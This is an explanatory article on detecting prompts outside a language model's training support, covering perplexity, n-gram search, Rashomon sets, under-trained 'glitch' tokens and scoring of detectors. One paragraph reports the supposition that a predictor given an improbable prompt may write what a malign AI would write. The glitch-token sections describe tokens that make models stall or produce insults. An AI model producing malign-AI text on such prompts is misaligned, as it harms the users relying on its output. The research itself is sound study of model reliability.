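# Detecting when a prompt falls outside a language model's training support

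## What it means for a prompt to lie outside the training support

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. For any prompt, the output is a list of probabilities that add up to one, whether the training data leave little doubt about what should follow or leave it open. A model's training support is the set of prompts for which its training data, together with the kind of model trained, settle what it should predict. Researchers have tried to flag prompts outside that set by searching the training text, checking how probable the prompt is under the model, measuring distances between internal representations, looking for signals of unfamiliarity inside the network, and comparing several models.

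### Tokens, next-token prediction and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary that often has 50,000 entries or more. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges pairs into bigger chunks according to a list of rules. The chunks can be odd. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, where "thanks" is a single token but "Thing" is split into "T" and "hing".

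Training runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the network so that the token that actually comes next gets a high probability. The training loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of that probability. Multiplying the next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text, its likelihood. Since every extra token makes this product smaller, people usually report a version corrected for length, the perplexity, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define in the standard way:

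$$\text{Perplexity}(w_1,\dots,w_n)=P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If three tokens in a row get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the model gave the text's tokens higher probabilities. Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare because the tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

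### Why the mathematical notion of support does not help

In probability theory, the support of a distribution over strings is the set of strings with probability above zero. For a trained language model, that is every string. The network's last step is a softmax, which turns each token's score z into e^z and divides it by the sum of these values over the vocabulary, and e^z is never zero. For example, the tokens "tha", "n" and "ks" never appear in a row in any training corpus, because the encoder always writes "thanks" as one token. Vieira and colleagues point out that a softmax model still gives that sequence some probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a small amount of a nearly uniform one. A small positive probability may therefore come from the nearly uniform part, with no evidence behind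 it.

If the support is instead defined as the strings that occur in the training text, nearly every long prompt falls outside it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, and a training set of 10^13 tokens contains at most 10^13 of them. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, so this comparison exaggerates the gap, but not by enough to matter. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for every run of tokens in Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its cutoff date. Only 5% of the token pairs were new, but 98% of the ten-token runs were, and the longest match was 66 tokens. A larger corpus would be of limited help because people invent new sentences all the time. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in *Speech and Language Processing*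 that even the entire web is too small for counting whole sentences.

A geometric definition of the training support is no more useful. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as prediction on inputs outside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Balestriero and colleagues argue that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. For points spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the number of training points needed for new ones to fall inside grows like 2^(d/2)/d, which is roughly 10^13 for 100 dimensions and 10^147 for 1,000. Since models often do well on inputs outside the hull, they conclude that extrapolation in this sense is no guide to how well a model generalizes.

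### Three separate questions

A prompt's text may be new, the prompt may come from a different distribution than the training data, and the training data may leave the prediction undetermined. Knowing whether one of these is true reveals very little about the others.

A string is new if it does not appear in the training corpus, which a search can establish. The Reddit posts and papers that Merrill and colleagues used are the kind of text the Pile contains, yet nearly every ten-token sequence in them was new.

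A distribution describes the process that produced a text, so tweets are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained only on news. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports little consensus on a general definition. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) counts an input as OOD when its probability under the training distribution falls below a threshold, but this rule also includes rare sentences from that distribution. A trained model's own likelihood is an even less reliable guide, since image models have rated unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones. For models trained on much of the web, it is hard to find an example that is certainly OOD. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates such examples by adding typos to the test stories for a planned small model, trained from scratch on clean, machine-written stories.

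A model isn't always less accurate on OOD text, either. In one experiment in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*, a classifier trained to label movie reviews as positive or negative got 93.8% of new movie reviews right and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews.

Whether the data determine the prediction needs a definition of its own. Take all models of a given kind, call the collection F, and write L(f) for the training loss of model f. Keep the models whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best:

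$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le \min_{g\in F}L(g)+\varepsilon\}$$

If all the models with near-best loss give the same next-token distribution for a prompt, up to some tolerance, the prompt lies inside the training support. If their distributions differ, the prediction is unconstrained. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, call such a prediction underdetermined. This collection of models is known as a Rashomon set. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trace the name to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 and the formal definition to work from 2019. They also found that the size of the set doesn't reliably indicate how much its models disagree. In their experiments, changing the random starting weights often left fewer models near the best loss than changing the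 order of the data did, but those models disagreed more. Nobody can inspect the whole set for a large language model, so in practice researchers train a handful of models and measure how much they disagree.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In these strings the counts always match, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the rule about order, so it has probability zero in training and lies outside the training support. The training loss therefore does not depend on how the model completes it. The trained model still completed such prompts with matching counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds. The team then trained two more models with an extra loss term, which encouraged matching counts in one and discouraged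 them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often the counts matched.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) considers languages defined by explicit rules, where the support in the mathematical sense is clear. It is the set of strings that obey every rule. Web text has no such rules, and most odd prompts are very improbable rather than impossible. Even so, a model can fail on an improbable prompt with almost no effect on its average loss. Suppose a prompt accounts for one position in 10^12 of the training data. A model that gives the right next token there a probability of 1% instead of 99% raises its average loss by about 5 × 10^-12. Requiring the loss to be within any realistic margin of the best possible would not exclude that model. Reizinger and colleagues prove something similar about in-context learning, the ability to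 pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified setting where an ideal predictor has this ability, they construct, for any margin however small, another predictor that is within that margin of the ideal one but fails once the prompt is long enough.

If F contains every conceivable function, practically every long prompt is unconstrained, including simple addition problems. The definition becomes useful only once we specify the kind of model: its architecture, its size, and which functions its training tends to produce. Madras and colleagues illustrate this with 20 networks trained on noisy points from a sine curve, with x between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2. They agreed more between 0 and 1, even though that gap contained no training points. Straight lines fitted to the same points would stay close together well beyond the data,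 but they would all be wrong there. A prediction is settled when the data and the kind of model together determine it, but it can still be false.

### Four prompts

| Prompt | New text? | Different distribution? | Prediction unconstrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "48,217 + 36,905 =" | very likely | no | no, for models that learn to add |
| "I tossed a fair coin and it landed on" | no | no | no |
| "The botanist Ilse Varnholt was born in the year" | yes | no | yes |
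| A news report dated ten years after the training data end | yes | yes | yes |

There are about eight billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and most of them presumably never appear as addition problems in a training corpus. If a prompt asks for one of these unseen sums and the correct answer is 85,122, models that have learned the procedure for addition well from their training examples will all give that answer. But if a model only stores the sums it has seen, its training data doesn't constrain its answer to this prompt.

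The coin toss is the opposite case. The outcome is unpredictable, so the model should split its probability between "heads" and "tails". Training text is full of coin tosses, so well-trained models will give the same split, even if writers favour heads. Uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that more data or a better model would remove is called epistemic. Hofmann and colleagues attribute aleatoric uncertainty to noise in the data and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of training data. A detector that flags every spread-out prediction will wrongly flag the coin toss.

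The botanist Ilse Varnholt does not exist, but the sentence about her is ordinary encyclopedia prose in which only the surname is surprising. Her name occurs nowhere in the training data, so a model that puts 60% on 1887 as her birth year and a model that puts 60% on 1923 can have exactly the same training loss. The loss does not require good models to fall back on the same broad spread of birth years for botanists, which would make the prediction settled, if not very informative.

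The dated news report is the hardest of the four, because the models could treat it as different kinds of text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes two possibilities. A model might forecast how the world will develop and write the news of that year, or it might treat the prompt as something written today that pretends to come from the future, such as fiction. No training text comes from after the cutoff, so the training data are consistent with both. Hubinger and colleagues guessed, from anecdotal tests of GPT-3.5, that models mostly treated such prompts as written in the present. They also thought training could change this, for instance by presenting texts in date order or labelling each with its date and web address.

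Hubinger and colleagues want to get useful work out of a pure predictor, a model that only predicts text and pursues no aims of its own, by describing to it a situation in which the desired text would exist. For example, one could give it the opening of a research report that solves a hard problem and have it predict the rest. But the valuable situations are the ones the training data do not contain. If all one knows about a model is that it was trained to predict, they write, it could have "arbitrary behavior off-distribution". An improbable description adds another risk, because a good predictor will infer whatever would best explain it. If the prompt describes a brilliant solution appearing at a time when no human could plausibly have written one, the model may predict what a malign AI would write. Anyone who wants to use a predictor this way therefore needs to know whether the training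 data determine its response to the description.

### How researchers score detectors

A detector gives each prompt a score and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. Researchers test the detector on ordinary prompts and on prompts they have chosen as out-of-distribution (OOD). If higher scores mean stranger prompts, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random OOD prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose three ordinary prompts score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD prompts score 3 and 5. The OOD prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

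But anyone who uses the detector has to choose a threshold. It must be 3 or lower to catch both OOD prompts in the example, and at 3 the detector also flags the ordinary prompt with a score of 4, giving a false positive rate of one in three. Papers usually fix one error rate at 5% and report the other, but they differ in which one they fix. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and reports the share of ordinary inputs flagged. Hofmann and colleagues set it so that 95% of the ordinary inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Lower is better in both cases, but the two figures are not interchangeable.

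A detector can have a high AUROC and still make many errors. Hofmann and colleagues tested a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples, using a model that summarizes BBC news. It reached an AUROC of 94.5% against Reddit posts but missed 51% of them. The problem is worse when OOD prompts are rare, because false flags can far outnumber correct ones. If 1,000 prompts in a million are OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 5% raises 950 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones.

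The labels in these tests record which dataset an input came from, so the scores measure how well a detector identifies inputs from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular detectors are instead built to measure whether a classifier is unsure of its label, or whether an input's internal features lie far from those of the training data. An image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and using distance between its features to detect pictures of dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537.

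## Tokens that were in the vocabulary but not in the training text

A prompt is most clearly outside the training support when it contains a token that never occurred in training. The training data have no example of what follows that token or how it should affect the rest of the text. Many language models have such tokens because developers fix the vocabulary before training and often build it from text other than the training data.

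### How " SolidGoldMagikarp" came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding these tokens by accident. They were grouping the tokens of OpenAI's GPT models by their embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a network looks up for each token. To see what the tokens in a group had in common, they looked for the one nearest the group's centre. They kept getting the same few odd tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the opening space is part of the token). Many of these were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings but, contrary to the researchers' first guess, they did not have the shortest vectors.

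Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. About 241 of these were fragments of familiar words that the model completed, such as "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty". The other 133 or so made the models stall, change the subject or produce insults.

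They suggested, as a partial explanation, that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Many of the strange strings appear to come from online shops, Reddit threads and game log files. Byte-pair encoding creates a token for any sequence that is frequent enough in the text it is built on, even if all the occurrences are in one place. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that repeats one very long Java variable name.

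The merging procedure also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. To build " TheNitromeFan", it first had to build " TheNitrome", but the tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name occurs. The string " TheNitrome" can therefore appear many times in the training text without the token ever appearing, and an ordinary text search would wrongly suggest that the token was there too.

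### What training does to an unseen token

A language model uses a token's input embedding to represent it in the prompt and its output embedding to score it as a candidate for the next position. Some models keep these two vectors separate, while others use the same vector for both, which is called tying the embeddings.

At each training step, the gradient gives the change to every weight that would reduce the loss. If a token is absent from the batch of text, its input embedding had no effect on the loss and its gradient is zero. Only weight decay can still change it. This is a common addition to training that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the input embedding e of an unseen token changes as follows:

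$$e\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,e$$

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, for example, each training step multiplies an unseen token's vector by 0.99999, so less than 1% of its length is left after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, the vector stays at its random starting value, which is usually small.

The training loss would be the same for any value of the token's input embedding. Two models that differ only in this vector fit the training data equally well but can respond differently to a prompt containing the token, so the prediction is unconstrained in the strict sense. Weight decay favours a value of zero, but for reasons unrelated to what the token means.

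The output embedding does change. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, and the score of token i is the product of h with that token's output embedding u_i. If p_i is the probability that the softmax then gives to the token, and y_i is 1 when token i is the correct one and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=(p_i-y_i)\,h$$

For an unseen token, y_i is always 0, so every position in the training text moves its output embedding u_i by −ηp_i h, a small step away from h. Two unseen tokens with similar probabilities get nearly the same steps. After enough steps, their output embeddings point in a similar direction, away from the average h. According to Land and Bartolo, this shared direction lets the model give very low scores to all tokens that are never correct.

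Unseen tokens end up with similar vectors, which makes it hard for the rest of the network to tell them apart. That may be why the GPT-3 model sometimes answered "SpaceEngineers", another token on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, when asked to repeat "EStreamFrame".

Rare tokens fall between those that never appeared in training and those that appeared often. *FRAGE* (2018) reported that the embeddings of rare words stay near the origin, where training starts them, while those of popular words move far away. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that over 200 billion tokens of training, the rarest group of tokens gets about a millionth as much gradient signal as the most common group.

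### Two indicators and a test

Land and Bartolo turned these two effects into indicators that need only the model's weights. One is the length, or norm, of the input embedding, where a short vector suggests an unseen token. For the other, take a set T of tokens that are known to be unused, average their output embeddings, and measure how far the direction of each token's output embedding is from that average:

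$$u_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}u_j,\qquad C_i=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

This cosine distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, so a low value suggests that the token was missing from the training text. The reference set can be placeholders that the developers reserved for later use or byte values that never occur in valid text. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on designing tokenizers for many languages, creates the set by adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training.

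The norm needs no reference set, but it depends on how the developers trained the model. In GPT-NeoX, weight decay affected only the embeddings in use at each step, so the norms of unseen tokens' embeddings stayed low without approaching zero. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no weight decay, and only its output embeddings were informative. When the input and output embeddings are tied, training updates to the output embedding also change the input vector, and Land and Bartolo use the cosine distance.

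Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and tested whether the model could produce those tokens. They wrote three prompts in which repeating the token is the obvious continuation. One shows a long run of identical trials of a device that copies its input. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

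OLMo's developers shared how often each token occurs in its training data, so the indicators could be checked directly against real counts. In version 1.7, which does use weight decay on the embeddings, both indicators correlated strongly with those counts, from tokens that never occur up to the most common ones. The researchers also checked the 2% cut-off by running the repetition test on the whole vocabulary. Of all 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 top candidates. The cut-off therefore caught 92% of the failures, and only about one in 3,000 of the remaining tokens failed.

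A token can fail the repetition test even if it appeared in training. The embedding of Jamba's special start-of-text token shows that it was in the training data, but the model was never trained to predict it and gives it a probability of about 10^-8 at most. Land and Bartolo also warn that some tokens pass the test and still cause errors in ordinary use.

### How common they are

In most of the models Land and Bartolo tested, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The share depended heavily on whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar text.

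| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed among those tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built on the model's own training corpus | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | taken from GPT-NeoX | 175 of 993 | 0.35% |
| GPT-J 6B | taken from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 | 0.40% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | extended from the one for GPT-4 | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.6% |

A list of tokens alone doesn't show which ones a given model has learned. The clearest example is GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokenizer, yet OLMo has over 17 times as many confirmed tokens. Similarly, the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed for GPT-J but not for GPT-2, which has the same vocabulary. For Qwen1.5, the true number is probably higher than the table shows, because 83% of the tested candidates were confirmed and there must be more beyond the 2% cut-off.

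These models are all old, but newer ones have the same problem. Tang, Qi and colleagues reported such tokens to nine affected providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic (*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, 2026). *From Where Words Come* (2026) examines the causes by applying Land and Bartolo's software to three code models from 2024 (CodeGemma, Qwen 2.5 Coder and StarCoder2). In the smallest version of StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them, which the paper attributes to a few large code repositories dominating the tokenizer's data.

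Outsiders can study the larger vocabulary of OpenAI's newer models through *gpt-oss*, whose weights are published. Its model card lists 201,088 tokens, an extension of the set used for GPT-4o. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examines the embeddings of these tokens for clues about GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam. Some Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites had embeddings with unusually large norms, but the models still failed to translate many of them. A search for small norms would miss these tokens. One reader of the post objected that many factors affect the norm, and that the usual interpretation depends on weight decay and untied embeddings, which outsiders can't assume.

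Broader definitions of a faulty token give much higher counts. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token of ten models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7, and counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary was faulty. These figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, because a model can repeat and spell a token correctly but miscount its characters. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the faulty tokens failed only the counting task. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same three tasks on older models and found that 7,895 of 182,517 tokens, or 4.3%, were faulty, but its prompts included worked examples, so the higher figures in *GlitchPatch* do not show that the problem has grown.

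GlitchPatch repairs a faulty token without changing the model. It replaces the token with others that spell the same text, choosing the split that works best in tests. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average, so in most cases the model could handle the text and had trouble only with the original token. For instance, one model identified "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly identified "fort awesome" as a library of icons.

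### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar combinations

Both indicators are computed one token at a time, but a prompt can be strange even if none of its tokens are. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) built such prompts. Computers store most characters outside the English alphabet as two to four bytes. Many tokenizers merge bytes without regard to character boundaries, so some tokens start or end in the middle of a character.

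Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the less trained half. From the rest, they took tokens that end with part of a character and joined each to one that begins with the missing part. They chose pairs that mix two writing systems, such as a Hindi letter followed by a Chinese character, because these are unlikely to occur in any training text. As a control, they paired tokens that were about equally well trained but contained only whole characters. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not repeat it in any of four prompts.

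| Model | Failures on split-character pairs | Failures on control pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5 | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 52 of 71 | 1 of 71 |
| Command R | 49 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

When Jang and colleagues cut the same phrases at character boundaries instead, Llama 3.1 failed on only 5% of them. Command R did not improve, and the researchers could not establish why.

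Split characters are an extreme case, but ordinary words can have a similar effect. Users in the discussion of *Opus 5 Glitch Text* found that a prompt of three common words and a dash could make Claude Opus 5 write the user's side of a conversation.

The indicators work because every token has its own vector, which shows signs of how often training changed it. Pairs of tokens have no vectors of their own. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, all made from the same 50,000 embeddings. The indicators therefore would not flag the invented botanist Ilse Varnholt if her name splits into common tokens. Checking whether a combination of tokens ever occurred in training requires searching the training text.

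## Looking a prompt up in the training corpus

Some developers publish their training text, and anyone with the right index can search all of it in a fraction of a second. A search shows whether a prompt's text is new, but it is much less useful for telling whether the training data determine the prediction.

### How to search a trillion tokens

Reading through a trillion tokens for every query would take far too long. A suffix array avoids this by sorting the text once, in advance. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use the toy string "aabaca", which has six suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

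| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| aabaca | 1 |
| abaca | 2 |
| aca | 4 |
| baca | 3 |
| ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the second column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Each occurrence of a search string is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts all the suffixes that start with that string next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "a" fill the first four rows, so "a" occurs four times. To find the first matching row, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain that row, and repeats. With a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps. The program finds the last matching row in the same way, then counts the rows from the first match to the last, including both.

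The infini-gram index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the sorted list. Indexing RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one machine. Counting the occurrences of a string of any length then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Infini-gram's public website and API also cover the Pile, C4 and Dolma, which was used to train the first OLMo models.

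The same index can serve as a crude language model. It finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On new documents from the same sources as the Pile, the median length of the matched ending was six tokens. The method gave the actual next token a probability above one half at 47% of all positions, and at more than 75% of positions where at least 15 tokens matched. A long match is therefore good evidence about the continuation, but most prompts do not have one.

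*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool built on this index for users of the OLMo models. It takes the model's response, finds distinctive passages that occur word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, and shows the source documents in about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that these documents did not necessarily cause the response and are not evidence that it is true.

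Exact matching also fails after superficial changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that occur in many documents. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did.

### Counting the pieces of a question

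In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether counts from the training text can predict a model's mistakes. They used RedPajama-INCITE models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training data. The models had to answer the open questions in TriviaQA and NQ-Open from memory. For the extractive questions in CoQA, they were given a passage, and the answer was usually a few words copied from it. In the main results, an answer counted as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer.

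The team split each question into n-grams, overlapping sequences of n tokens, with n from 1 to 5. Their first score is the average number of times the n-grams G(z) of a text z occur in the corpus:

$$S_{\text{raw}}(z)=\frac{1}{|G(z)|}\sum_{g\in G(z)}\text{Count}(g)$$

A few common sequences can dominate this average. One question, for example, is who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on February 21, 1848. The sequence "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times in the corpus, while " Manifesto", which the tokenizer splits into three tokens, occurs 1.6 million times. " Manifesto" accounts for 94% of the combined count of the five example sequences that Zhang and colleagues list from this question.

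The second score measures how often the last token of each n-gram follows the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

$$S_{\text{ng}}(z)=\frac{1}{T-n+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n+1}\log\frac{\text{Count}(g_t^{\,n})+\epsilon}{\text{Count}(g_t^{\,n-1})+\epsilon}$$

where g_t^n is the n-gram that starts at position t, g_t^(n−1) is the same sequence without its last token, and ε is 10^-8. If the first two tokens of a three-token sequence occur 1,000 times and the third follows them 10 times, the sequence contributes log 0.01, or −4.6. If the third token never follows them, the contribution is about −25.

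As written, the formula oddly gives the best possible contribution, 0, when even the shorter sequence never occurs, because both counts are zero and the fraction is ε/ε = 1. About 21% of the four-token sequences in NQ-Open questions are missing from the corpus, so roughly a fifth of the five-token sequences would get this value. Zhang and colleagues did find that five-token sequences worked worse than shorter ones, which they attributed to so many of them being missing.

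### What the counts predicted

On the open questions, counts for the prompt separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, the prompt counts had no measurable relation to correctness, which makes sense because the answer is in the supplied passage. The average log-probability the model gave its own answer predicted correctness better than the prompt counts did on all three sets.

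The team then trained small classifiers to recognize wrong answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones so that guessing would score 0.5. One version used only the log-probability of the answer. The other added the log-probability of the prompt and the best counts for both the prompt and the answer. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with the simplest decision tree (average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs):

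| Question set | Answer log-probability only | With raw counts | With the n-gram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.772 ± 0.025 |
| NQ-Open | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.552 ± 0.141 |
| CoQA | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.712 ± 0.008 |

The gain on TriviaQA is well within the spread between runs. Part of the large gain on NQ-Open comes from comparing against a weak tree, since a single threshold on the log-probability already reached 0.642 ± 0.126 there. Another part probably comes from a formatting fault. The model sometimes wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, and the counts for its output made these cases easy to pick out regardless of whether the training text covered the question.

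The gain also did not appear in the smaller model. Under a more lenient definition of a correct answer, adding raw counts raised accuracy on NQ-Open from 0.501 to 0.610 for the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 0.602 to 0.551 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

### Why matching words is weak evidence

A sequence's absence from the corpus is weak evidence that a prompt falls outside the training support, because missing sequences are common. In NQ-Open, 44% of the five-token sequences never occur in the corpus. In CoQA the figure is 25%, and the missing sequences include ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him". As with unseen sums, the training data can determine a prediction even if the prompt's text is new.

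Familiar words aren't strong evidence of training support either. A large corpus may contain nearly all the short phrases in "What did Julius Caesar eat for breakfast on his tenth birthday?" many times without containing the answer. The experiment also tested whether answers were correct. A settled prediction can be false, for instance if thousands of web pages repeat the same misconception, so even a perfect measure of training support would miss some mistakes.

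A better search checks whether the things a claim connects occur together in the corpus. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides when a model should consult Wikipedia. It first counts how often the names in a question occur in the training corpus and retrieves passages if the average is below 1,000. As the model writes its answer, a second, much smaller model extracts the pairs of names that each sentence connects. If a pair never occurs within the same 1,000 tokens of training text, the system retrieves more passages and the main model rewrites the sentence. The invented botanist Ilse Varnholt would fail the first check because her name never occurs in the corpus.

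On a set of multi-step questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 20.1% correctly without retrieval, 25.3% with the best competing method and 32.7% with this method. Across three model sizes and two sets of questions, the gain over the best competitor was 5 to 12 percentage points. Removing the check on pairs lowered the score by 5.1 points, and removing the check on single names lowered it by 2.5. These figures measure how much the answers improved after retrieval, so they do not give the checks' error rates.

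Min and colleagues point out that the absence of a pair of names from the corpus is more informative than its presence. If two names never occur together, the corpus probably contains no direct statement of how they are related, but names that do occur together may appear in an unrelated context. Aliases cause false alarms, for example when the corpus has "New York City" and the model writes "NYC". A pair can also be missing even though the answer follows from two separate documents, such as one that gives a person's birthplace and another that gives the country where that place is located.

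In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on facts that were in their training data and facts that could not have been. They wrote multiple-choice questions from documents in the training text and collected others about events after the models' release. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 80% to 83% of the questions from training documents but only about 44% of those about later events. These scores exaggerate the difference because the team had removed every question about later events that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts.

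### Known facts in unfamiliar wording

Even if the corpus contains a fact, the model may be unable to use it when the prompt words it differently. To study this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes, which are small classifiers, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations at the last token. They also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

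The team then altered the statements. They added between one and five typos, inserted stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a drop in performance can't simply mean that a probe trained on clean text fails on messy text.

On the original version of the simplest dataset, all three methods separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The separation got worse as the statements became less familiar. When Haller and colleagues fitted a line to the AUROC against the average perplexity of each version, the standardized slope for this model was −0.43 and −0.46 with the two kinds of probe and −0.64 when they asked the model directly.

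However, the ten models differed a lot. With the more flexible probe on the same dataset, the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but −0.07 ± 0.07 for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is hardly different from zero. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, neither Gemma model showed a clear decline. The brittleness is common, but the paper's conclusion that representations degrade regardless of the model is too strong.

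Haller and colleagues used perplexity to measure familiarity because most developers keep their training data secret. They checked this choice with OLMo by counting how often the six-token sequences in the statements occur in its training corpus, Dolma. Across a dozen versions of one dataset, average perplexity was lower when the counts were higher, with a correlation of −0.69. This correlation is based on averages, so it does not show that perplexity tracks the counts equally well for individual prompts. When the team used the counts instead of perplexity, the separation still got worse as statements became less familiar.

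Translation was an exception because it damaged the separation without measurably raising perplexity. A detector that relies on perplexity would miss this kind of failure.

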